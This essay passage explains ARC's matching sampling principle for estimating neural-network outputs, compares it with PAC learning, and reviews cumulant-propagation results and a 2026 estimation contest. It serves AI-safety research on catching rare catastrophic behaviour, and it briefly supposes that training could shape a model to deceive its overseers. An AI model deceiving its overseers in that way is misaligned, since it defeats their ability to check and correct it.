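Their other problem was to estimate the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. A row estimate ignores the rule about columns, a column estimate ignores the rule about rows, and a matrix estimate ignores both.

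Linear regression merges the row, column and matrix estimates accurately when D draws the entries from a bell curve. But the merged estimate can be negative even when the table has no negative entries. For a three-by-three table containing a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are 0 and the matrix estimate is about 0.008. The merged estimate is about −0.002, and the true value is 0.

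For tables without negative entries, a more natural way to merge the estimates is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the matrix estimate. This never gives a negative answer, but the researchers knew of no natural distribution over which its errors average zero. The accuracy criterion therefore rules out a sensible estimate while allowing one that can give impossible answers. This is a good reason to doubt the criterion, though it doesn't prove that no estimator could meet every demand.

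They gave up accuracy as a way of formalising the principle, without finding a replacement that satisfied them. Their main objection was that the choice of D seemed arbitrary. PAC learning avoids that choice by requiring success for every D, but this would demand too much of a heuristic estimator. If its errors had to average to zero under every distribution, including those that put all their probability on a single quantity, it would have to estimate every quantity exactly.

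### Coherence and truth

Apart from accuracy over D, these criteria describe what makes a set of estimates rational. They are closer to Hume's rules for judging causes and effects, or to philosophers' search for rules of good induction, than to Valiant's definition. A PAC guarantee specifies an error ε and a class of problems on which a learner achieves it. Linearity specifies neither, and the estimator that favours nines shows that coherent estimates can be far from the truth.

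The 2022 paper proposed a test for estimators. The tester collects informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing, along with the estimates those arguments support. The estimator should reproduce those estimates and keep to them even when someone adds misleading arguments. It should also do this on hidden examples, so that nobody can program in the answers. The test is demanding, but it measures agreement with mathematicians' judgment, and in that respect it resembles reflective equilibrium, which Harman and Kulkarni criticised.

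There is still a good case for coherence. A guarantee about averages allows large errors in rare cases, as the penguins showed, whereas linearity and respect for proofs apply to every estimate. We can also detect a violation without knowing the right answer. An estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square is wrong, even if nobody can calculate the true value. And a standard based on arguments is meant to reflect what the available reasons support. An estimate of 90 for the twenty digits was reasonable before anyone calculated them, although the answer was 78.

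Coherent estimates can become accurate only if useful arguments also exist. In a later overview, a researcher at ARC accepts that presumptions of independence can fail, but holds that a further argument would explain any such failure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has stated a similar idea as a "no-coincidence principle". In 1853, for example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have since found a heuristic explanation, though it probably took them many decades.

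Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove such a principle for an interesting estimator. Their evidence for the principle was that mathematicians have so far explained most of the regularities they have studied closely. That is an inductive argument, so the principle has much the same standing as the uniformity of nature had for Hume. Even if the principle is true, someone still has to find the arguments an estimator needs.

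Researchers saw from the start that heuristic estimators lacked a measure of success. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues expected that even multiplying averages throughout a computation would usually do better than always answering 0, but they found it hard to define a sense in which they could prove this "better than nothing". They could have defined one by choosing a distribution of random computations, but the results might not have applied to realistic cases. In 2024 ARC wrote that, without formal properties, researchers are left with "vague subjective questions" about what a reasonable estimator would do. The properties ARC had were not enough to settle those questions, and none set an acceptable level of error.

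ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a new goal of estimating the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling can. ARC considered this goal "more concrete" than its earlier ones. It also provides a measure that the coherence criteria lacked, because anyone can calculate the error to expect from sampling with a given amount of computation.

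## The matching sampling principle compared with the PAC definition

Suppose a neural network outputs 1 for berries it classifies as edible and 0 for the rest, and we want its average output over all possible berries. We can run it on N randomly drawn berries and average the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of a single output divided by N. An output that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so with 10,000 runs the typical error is at most half a percentage point, however large or strange the network is.

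ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a *mechanistic estimator*, given suitable advice, can always do at least this well in about the same time. A mechanistic estimator works from the structure of the network and never relies on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

### The statement

An architecture M is the fixed layout of a network or other program, and the parameters θ are the numbers that complete it. M_θ(x) is the output on an input x, which is a string of n random bits. In its first version, the principle has this form:

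For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an advice string π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, ε) takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here 1/ε² plays the role of N. Sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of exactly ε² times the variance, so conditions 1 and 2 require the estimator to match sampling on time and accuracy. The same estimator must work for every setting of the parameters. The advice may depend on θ, but the same advice must work for every ε. ARC keeps the advice short partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, and partly because it thinks an object with much more structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

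### Advice that contains the answer

ARC itself points out a flaw in this version. Someone who knows that a network's average output is 0.37 can write "0.37" in the advice, and the estimator can copy it. Valiant's definition prevents a similar trick by fixing the learner before the target rule. ARC's first version fixes the estimator before θ, but the advice comes after θ and can contain the answer.

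ARC's repair is to split the input into a *context* c and a remainder x. Whoever writes the advice must do so before c is drawn at random, and the estimator then has to estimate the average output for that particular c. For the berry network, c might describe a valley and x a berry that grows there. The advice must help with a valley that its writer couldn't foresee. Condition 2 becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

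and the order of the other parts stays the same. If forty yes-or-no features describe a valley, there are about 1.1 trillion possible valleys, and a list of their averages won't fit into advice for a network with a million weights. With only a thousand possible valleys the list would fit again, so the principle would then depend on condition 3 to exclude it.

The estimator has to be accurate on average over contexts, not in every context. Suppose M treats the context c as a computer program and runs it on x. If the estimator had to be accurate for every c, it would have to predict the average output of any program, however hard to predict, using advice written without knowledge of that program. ARC considers this requirement too strong.

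Because the error is averaged over valleys, an estimator can meet the standard and still be badly wrong in a few of them, as the penguin example showed. Suppose that in half the valleys the network gives every berry the same label, and in the other half it labels exactly half the berries edible. The average variance is then 1/8. With 100 runs, ε² is 0.01, so the average squared error can be as large as 0.00125. An estimator could therefore answer 0 where the truth is 1 in one valley out of 800, provided it was exact everywhere else. Sampling would never make that mistake, because even one run gives the right answer in a valley where every berry gets the same label.

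The principle is very general, because M can be a machine that treats θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. Any other architecture, if its runs are short enough, can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its parameters, so an estimator for this one case would also work for the others. ARC also considers a version it calls "arguably bold", which places a random program in c and gives the estimator no advice. As ε shrinks, the estimates would have to approach the true values for every program, and the estimator would have to find each program's structure itself.

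### Finding the advice

Advice is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters θ, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π and takes at most a fixed multiple of T's time. The estimator must match sampling on average over both c and s. In practice, E would monitor the network's training and build up the advice as structure appears. If this took as long as the training, it would double the computation needed to produce a network.

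The main version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst parameters and E can choose the most helpful advice. The difference between the versions resembles the difference in PAC learning between having enough examples to identify a good three-term rule and being able to find it in a feasible time.

The advice may also include claims that the estimator can't check. Suppose T tries millions of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average is high purely by luck, so no feature of the network explains it. E has access to the search, so its advice can state that the network was selected this way, but the estimator has to rely on that statement without checking it. ARC accepts this because the accuracy guarantee already covers whatever advice E tends to produce. Some of what ARC calls explanation is therefore closer to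 an unverified report. Requiring checkable advice would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of θ, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) says that formally the advice can be any string of bits. ARC has explored using a compressed version of θ. Researchers would first find an estimator that needs no advice and works for parameters that can't be compressed. For any other network, the advice would be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs it, and the estimator would work from that program. The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the network compressible. The compression bounds for deep networks also use short descriptions, but they use them to limit how much a network can have memorised, whereas here the description would indicate why the network behaves as it does.

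A very short description may take too long to use. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine AlphaZero, but recovering the network from them means repeating its training. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

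### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and explains the idea with an example. An estimator is given advice that suggests a network's average output is 0 and contains nothing else useful. The estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs, and every output is 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because a hundred inputs are known to give 1 and there is no reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. For n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

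If the network always outputs 1, this answer is almost as wrong as it could be. The variance is then zero and sampling makes no error, so under the principle the mechanistic estimator must be exact too. ARC believes that a short explanation exists whenever a network behaves like this, but the estimator is not allowed to answer 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

This refusal resembles the behaviour of Schulte's cautious ornithologist, who never concludes that all ravens are black. It is even closer to Wolpert's average over all possible worlds, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticised for assuming that nothing can be learned. Unlike Wolpert's forager, the mechanistic estimator can deduce how one output bears on another, because it has the network's full description. But it still needs a starting estimate for the unchecked inputs, here 0, which comes from presumptions such as independence.

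Hilton similarly describes the forbidden step as assuming that whatever made a few sampled outputs large is also present elsewhere, without finding out what it was. A mechanistic estimator has to identify the reason before it generalises. Hilton says that ARC's researchers now rarely fail to agree on whether an algorithm counts as mechanistic, though the notion isn't precise enough for an outsider to apply.

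The ban also covers the parts of a network. Winer says that an estimator may not infer that two neurons are correlated from their correlation in a hundred runs, even if it calculated the distribution of an earlier layer mechanistically and drew the hundred samples from that. The same applies to any more complicated object derived from the network.

### Checking deliberately

A mechanistic estimator may run the network as often as its time allows. ARC gives the example of a circuit with a hundred input bits whose average output seems at first to be 0.5 but is about 0.49. Over so many inputs, that difference is too large to be an accident. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs.

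Different parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs. For example, suppose one gate outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, a second outputs 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and a third outputs 1 if the first two gates both do. Treating the first two gates as independent gives an average of 1/16 for the third. The true average is 1/8, because the third gate outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1. Given advice that the first two gates share x₂, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

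Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and happen to be 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The only advice the estimator then needs is that the other ninety bits don't matter. It runs the circuit on as many of the 1,024 combinations as it can, and counts each of the others as one half. If the 1,024 outputs are like fair coin tosses, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows.

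| Runs | Sampling | Checking different combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

The estimator has a lower error than sampling in every row, but at 512 runs it only halves sampling's error. The outputs are effectively random, so no analysis can replace the runs. This is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling. It expects them to do far better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

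### The Liouville sum

Winer gives a more mathematical example. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 when i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 when it has an odd number. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to N, where N is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion.

Sampling calculates λ for m random numbers and returns the average. The mechanistic estimator's first estimate of S is 0, on the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time. The values are also presumed to be unrelated, so finding that one of them is −1 lowers the estimate by 1/N and leaves the guesses about the others unchanged. After m checks, the mechanistic estimator returns the sum of the m values divided by N, whereas sampling divides the same sum by m. If 5,100 of 10,000 checked values are −1, sampling returns −0.02 and the mechanistic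 estimator returns about −0.0000002.

Winer allows the estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, but the estimator would be non-mechanistic if it assumed that the unchecked values resemble the checked ones.

Winer also remarks that the independence of the values, though unproven, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the hypothesis doesn't imply that the values are independent. It is equivalent to the statement that, for any a > 0, the sum λ(1) + … + λ(N) grows no faster than a constant times N^(1/2 + a). Mathematicians call this near-square-root cancellation, because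 the total of N fair coin tosses, counted as +1 and −1, is typically about √N. S therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N. The hypothesis doesn't specify the constant, so it alone gives no numerical limit for N = 2^30.

A small total doesn't make the individual values independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... has even smaller totals, but every term is predictable. The Liouville values are also related to each other. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i), and someone who has calculated λ for every number up to 2^29 therefore knows it for every even number up to 2^30. Even the much weaker claim that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) agree about half the time doesn't follow from a small total. It is a case of a conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla.

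The running total also behaves less like a series of coin tosses than one might expect. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that it is never positive after the first term. This holds for every number up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next. A running total of fair coin tosses would stay on one side of zero for that long in fewer than one in 30,000 attempts. Number theorists can explain why the total tends to be negative, as they can explain the bias Chebyshev noticed among the primes. The example gives some support to ARC's view that where a presumption of independence fails, there is a reason to find. It also shows that induction can mislead, since Pólya's conjecture is false despite holding in more than 900 million cases.

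For estimating S, whether the terms cancel matters more than whether they are independent. If their total is about as large as it would typically be for coin tosses, S is around 0.00003, and an estimator that outputs 0 without checking any terms is about as accurate as sampling with a billion draws.

### The two definitions side by side

| | PAC learning | Matching sampling principle |
|---|---|---|
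| What the method must cover | Every target in a class H | Every parameter setting of an architecture M |
| What is hidden | The target rule | Nothing, but the average is slow to compute |
| Distribution | Unknown, and may be any D | Known |
| Limited resource | Number of examples, and in Valiant's version time | Computation, about 1/ε² runs |
| Allowance for failure | Error above ε with probability at most δ | Squared error averaged over contexts |
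| Competitor | The best rule in H (agnostic case) | Sampling with the same computation |
| Outside help | None in the plain version | Advice π |

The class in PAC learning and the architecture in ARC's principle have similar roles, but the architecture does less to make the task possible. No learner can succeed with the class of all rules, while ARC's principle is supposed to hold even when M can run any program. These claims are compatible because a learner gets only examples of the target, while an estimator gets all of θ. The no-free-lunch theorem depends on two targets that match on the learner's examples, but an estimator can always distinguish two different networks by their weights.

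The forager must learn D from the sample, at least indirectly. ARC's estimator receives a distribution it can reason about, such as random bits, though the architecture may begin with a component that turns random bits into realistic pictures. Nobody can deduce how often people will ask for homework help from a system that answers the public's questions. Winer accepts that researchers would have to learn this from samples, and considers it safe because training may have shaped a model to deceive us, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. The guarantee would then depend on Hume's uniformity principle, since it would cover future users only if they resemble past ones.

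The allowances for failure are easier to convert. If the squared error averages at most some number over contexts, it can exceed a hundred times that number in at most 1 percent of them. This gives a statement with a δ, but a much weaker one than the forager's, since the forager needs few extra examples to reduce δ.

### A competitive guarantee

In the realizable case, PAC learning guarantees an error below a fixed ε. The matching sampling principle instead guarantees an error no larger than some other method's, as agnostic learning and the regret bounds for expert advice do. Its form is therefore closer to theirs than to Valiant's original definition.

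In one respect, however, the matching sampling principle offers a stronger guarantee than agnostic learning, because it limits absolute error. A regret bound only limits how much worse the forager does than its best adviser, so a forager with sixteen bad advisers can still predict badly. For outputs between 0 and 1, sampling with 10,000 runs has a typical error of at most half a percentage point on any network, and an estimator that matches sampling has the same guarantee.

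But a guarantee on absolute error is of little use for rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion. With 10,000 runs, sampling has an expected squared error of 10^−13. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 10^−18, which is 100,000 times smaller, without examining the network. The principle requires more accuracy for larger budgets, but sampling only becomes as accurate as the constant answer at about a billion runs. With fewer runs, matching sampling is not evidence that an estimator has detected the danger.

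ARC cares most about such cases, and it hopes to do much better than sampling on them. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an estimator can infer from the network's structure that they are independent. It can then multiply the probabilities to get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. ARC argues that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network should greatly outperform it on networks with this much structure. This is a conjecture beyond the matching sampling principle itself.

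The competitive form also makes condition 3 essential. Sampling trivially matches sampling, so without the word "mechanistic" the principle would be true but uninteresting. Valiant's definition has no such condition. Any learner that meets the numerical requirements satisfies it, and the definition is hard to satisfy because for many classes no such learner exists. The difficulty of ARC's principle lies entirely in "mechanistic", its only undefined term. ARC can't remove the term by requiring estimators to beat sampling by a wide margin, because no method can do so on functions whose values are effectively random.

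### An inductive benchmark

Sampling infers unobserved outputs from observed ones, so ARC is measuring a deductive method against an inductive one. Despite Hume's problem, sampling has a provable error bound, because the tester draws inputs uniformly at random from all 2^n and the network doesn't change in the meantime. Drawing the inputs this way guarantees that the sample comes from the distribution being estimated, whereas the forager can only hope that the berries in the sample and the berries to come follow one distribution.

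Sampling is still a form of induction, even though a theorem takes us from random draws to a small expected error. The theorem shows that most samples are representative, but not that the sample in hand is one of them, so a sampler who treats it as representative goes beyond what has been observed. The forager's 1 − δ guarantee had the same limitation.

The draws also have to be truly random. Computers usually produce "random" inputs with a *pseudorandom generator*, a fixed procedure that expands a short seed into a long sequence. Suppose a generator accepts 32-bit seeds and we use it to draw 10,000 inputs of 100 bits each. Across all seeds, it can produce at most 43 trillion different inputs, out of about 10^30. A network built to output 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 on all others has an average output of about 3 × 10^−17, but sampling will give an estimate of 1 whichever seed we choose.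 Nobody expects to meet such a network by accident, but that expectation relies on a presumption of independence between the generator and the network, which truly random draws don't require.

So sampling and mechanistic estimation differ less in practice than in their descriptions. Sampling, as people usually perform it, relies on one presumption of independence, between the inputs and the network. A mechanistic estimator may rely on thousands of such presumptions about relations inside the network, and no general theorem bounds the error if some of them are false.

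### Reasons to believe the principle

ARC's main argument is that if a network's average differs from a sensible first estimate by more than chance can explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and the estimator can be given that structure as advice. Whatever remains is effectively random, and choosing which random values to check is at least as good as sampling them. If an estimator still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that its advice was incomplete.

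Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture more broadly that mechanistic estimators can match any estimation procedure if they have access to the process that trained or selected the parameters. They note that this would make it possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

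In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who heads ARC, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, largely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The main version of the matching sampling principle needs something like the first claim, and "train and explain" also needs the second. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

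### Reasons for doubt

The argument from structure is almost impossible to refute. Whenever an estimator fails, one can say that better advice exists, and nobody can prove otherwise as long as "mechanistic" has no definition. In contrast, one can refute the claim that a class is PAC learnable by proving that its VC dimension is infinite. Particular cases of "train and explain" are easier to test, because researchers either find an explaining algorithm that works for a given architecture or they don't, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

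The record of explained phenomena may also be a poor guide to neural networks, because people choose which regularities to study and tend to publish the ones they can explain. Training searches through billions of parameters, and it doesn't select for networks with explanations short enough or quick enough to use. Christiano acknowledges that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

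Experiments on small language models give another reason for caution. Hilton reports tests on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word first, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and the computing budget allowed about 100,000 runs. The best method that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling, but methods based on *importance sampling*, which draws rare inputs more often and then corrects for this, did better still. The method that used internals was hardly mechanistic, because it began by running samples and looked only at the last layer, so these results don't refute the principle. But they show that plain sampling is a modest baseline. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require a mechanistic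 estimator to outperform every sampling method.

David Matolcsi, who worked on theory at ARC for just over a year, became skeptical of its research programme and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Those posts predate most of the work on the principle, so they count mainly against the older hope of finding explanations. Researchers who want explanations that people can understand have also had trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. ARC's advice, however, doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

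The principle is easiest to test when there is no learned structure, because no advice is needed. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by mathematical induction, where one proves the simplest case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Networks with random weights are part of the simplest case. Trained networks would be the next step, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

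## Tests of the criterion on random neural networks

Wu and colleagues tested whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP of width n takes n numbers as input. Each hidden layer forms n weighted sums of the numbers it receives and replaces every negative sum with zero, an operation called *ReLU*. The inputs come from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and the weights come from one with average 0 and variance 2/n, which is a standard way to set weights before training. The estimator has to average over inputs with the weights fixed, whereas most earlier theory fixes the input and studies how the output varies over random weights. The researchers then average the estimator's squared error over many networks.

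### Pushing a distribution through the layers

Their method is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve and are all zero for an exact one.

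1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The averages are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each layer's weighted sums. This step is exact. If the terms are independent, for example, a weight w multiplies a term's average by w, its variance by w² and its third cumulant by w³, and the results add up.
3. Estimate the cumulants after ReLU, treating the sums as nearly bell-shaped and correcting for whichever higher cumulants the method tracks. This step is approximate.
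4. Repeat for every layer and return the averages at the end.

Consider one neuron whose weighted sum has average 0 and variance 1. ReLU turns the negative half of the bell curve into zeros, which leaves an average output of 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average of the squared output is 0.5, half of what it was before, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. For a sum with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

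μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives two independent outputs of this kind, h₁ and h₂, and forms the sum 2h₁ − h₂. The sum has average 0.399 and variance 5 × 0.341 = 1.704. If it followed a bell curve, its average after ReLU would be 0.744, but the true average is 0.646. The sum is far from bell-shaped because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when h₁ and h₂ are both zero. Including the third cumulant lowers the estimate only to 0.718.

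The approximation is much better in a wide network, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to a bell curve whatever distributions the terms have. Suppose the neuron receives 256 such outputs, 136 with a weight of 0.088 and 120 with a weight of −0.088. The bell-curve estimate is 0.683, and the third and fourth cumulants change it by only about 0.0002.

Some approximation errors don't shrink as a network gets wider. If two sums have average 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus smaller terms. For different neurons, ρ is typically about 1/√n at width n. At width 256 that is 1/16, and keeping only the first term gives an answer 2 percent too low. But for a neuron's covariance with itself, ρ = 1, and the first term alone is 27 percent too low at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore treat quantities that involve the same neuron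 more than once separately and more accurately. They also track one extra total when the highest order is odd. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

### Two theorems

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. At width 256 there are 65,536 entries in the table of covariances and about 17 million in the third-order table. Let K be the highest order tracked. Wu and colleagues proved two results about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU, and independent bell-curve weights of variance 2/n:

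- **Theorem 5.1.** As n grows, an estimator achieves a squared error of order ε², averaged over networks, in time of order n²/ε².
- **Theorem 5.2.** If ε² is at most of order 1/n², an estimator achieves this in time of order n/ε².

One run of the network takes about n² steps per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The first estimator takes time of the same order, and the second is faster by a factor of n. In both theorems, ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

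Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/n^K, and the basic method takes about n^(K+1) steps. Sampling needs n^K runs for the same accuracy, which is n^(K+2) steps, so the basic method is n times faster. But if ε is slightly too small for order K, the basic method has to track cumulants up to order K+1 and loses this advantage, which is why Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that it matches sampling. The faster method stores the largest table of cumulants in a factorized form, which reduces the number of steps by another factor of n.

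These theorems meet the numerical part of ARC's criterion for a class of networks, with an estimator that never runs the network. They don't cover ReLU networks, the usual kind, because ReLU isn't a polynomial, although the researchers expect they could extend the proofs. The error is averaged across networks, so an estimator can do badly on a few of them. The constants hidden in "of order" may depend on the depth and on how fast ε shrinks. Nobody can use these theorems to calculate how wide a network has to be before the estimator does better, whereas the forager could calculate in advance that 532 berries would be enough.

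### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide to find out what happens at realistic widths. They ran each network about 17 billion times to get a nearly exact answer, then compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations each used.

| Hidden layers | Best cumulant methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | roughly 10 to 100 times better |
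| 8 | worse once they track fourth-order cumulants |

At eight layers, tracking more cumulants therefore made the method less competitive. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, a deeper network needs to be wider to keep this bound small, and the fourth-order method should beat sampling again at eight layers if the network is wide enough.

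The comparison counts operations rather than running time. According to Hilton, the algorithms often ran slower than sampling because nobody had seriously tried to optimise them.

The results for rare events are more impressive. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the sum exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of passing the test. They used third-order cumulants, which took about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For an event with a probability of one in 570,000, about a hundred times too rare to expect even once in that many runs, the method's typical error was under 30 percent of the probability. Always answering 0 gives an error of 100 percent, and sampling does even worse on events this rare. The method also beat three other baselines for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.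 It must therefore have extracted information about these events from the weights.

The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so they can guide training. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using estimated error in place of error measured on samples. The student learned this way, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because its weights stop being random once training begins.

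### Products of random factors

The Alignment Research Center has tried similar methods on other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* discusses averages of a product of many random factors. One example is counting the solutions of a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Each clause rules out one in eight of the ways to set the variables. With 20 variables and 40 random clauses, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 2^20 × (7/8)^40, or about 5,000 solutions.

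Clauses that share a variable aren't independent. Two independent clauses would both hold in 76.6 percent of cases, whereas "a or b or c" and "a or d or e" both hold in 78.1 percent, and "a or b or c" and "not a or d or e" both hold in 75 percent. An estimator that kept track of every such overlap would soon be too slow. ARC's method adds one clause at a time and then simplifies the result, keeping the information most likely to affect the final answer, given what is known about how the remaining clauses will be drawn. Cumulant propagation similarly calculates one layer's effect and then drops the terms that contribute too little to justify the computation they require.

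The methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on these puzzles and on the probability that a set of random neurons in one layer are all active. They do worse on the permanent of a random table of 0s and 1s. Matching sampling is trivial if the entries are 1 and −1 instead, because the terms of the permanent are then uncorrelated. So among random problems that look alike, some are much harder for an estimator than others.

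### A contest that allowed sampling

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entries of any kind, including sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Entrants had to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of operations. In both main phases, the score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by a tenth if the share was smaller, so lower scores were better.

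The warm-up round used networks 256 wide and 8 layers deep, and the organizers thought the leading entries combined variants of cumulant propagation with trained networks. Phase 1 used networks of the same width but 32 layers deep, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of a network. Afterwards, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods had "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

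The contestants' write-ups fit that description. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, combined a structured, non-random set of inputs with an analytic calculation for the early layers. The entry in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) used evenly spread inputs for the first 31 layers and an analytic formula for the last. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes an entry that relied on cumulants instead.

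| Phase 1 entry | Public score (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi | 9.1 |
| skye_nygaard | 15.5 |
| Plain sampling, as reported by skye_nygaard | 64.7 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* | 99.7 |

These scores are from the public leaderboard, and the prizes don't depend on them. AIcrowd planned to award the prizes by rerunning each team's chosen entry on networks that no contestant had seen. One contestant said the Phase 2 winners would be announced on 15 November 2026.

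### Whether a fixed set of inputs is mechanistic

Neither of the two leading entries in the table used plain random sampling, so it is worth asking whether they count as mechanistic. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods replace random inputs with inputs spread more evenly than chance would spread them. In the experiments at width 256, one such method was between 1 and 10 times better than sampling. skye_nygaard's set is a *5-design*, which means that averaging over it gives exactly the right answer for every polynomial of degree 5 or less on the sphere. (A sphere is enough because doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling.)

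For a single standard normal input, the three points −√3, 0 and √3, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, have the same property. If a network computed a polynomial of degree 5, running it on those three points would be enough to prove its average. For a single ReLU, however, they give 0.289, when the true average is 0.399. The method is deductive for the part of the function that a low-degree polynomial can capture. For the rest, it relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like the tested ones.

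By ARC's informal rule, that assumption makes the method non-mechanistic. Choosing the inputs deterministically doesn't change this, since in the Liouville example Winer of ARC allowed a mechanistic estimator to check either the first m numbers or m random ones. Pepper (2026), a contestant, took the same view in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*. The contest was for methods better than running the network many times, and Pepper objected that "Quasi-Monte Carlo is running it many times". Pepper's entry carried averages, second moments and some third-order information through all 32 layers without running the network on any input.

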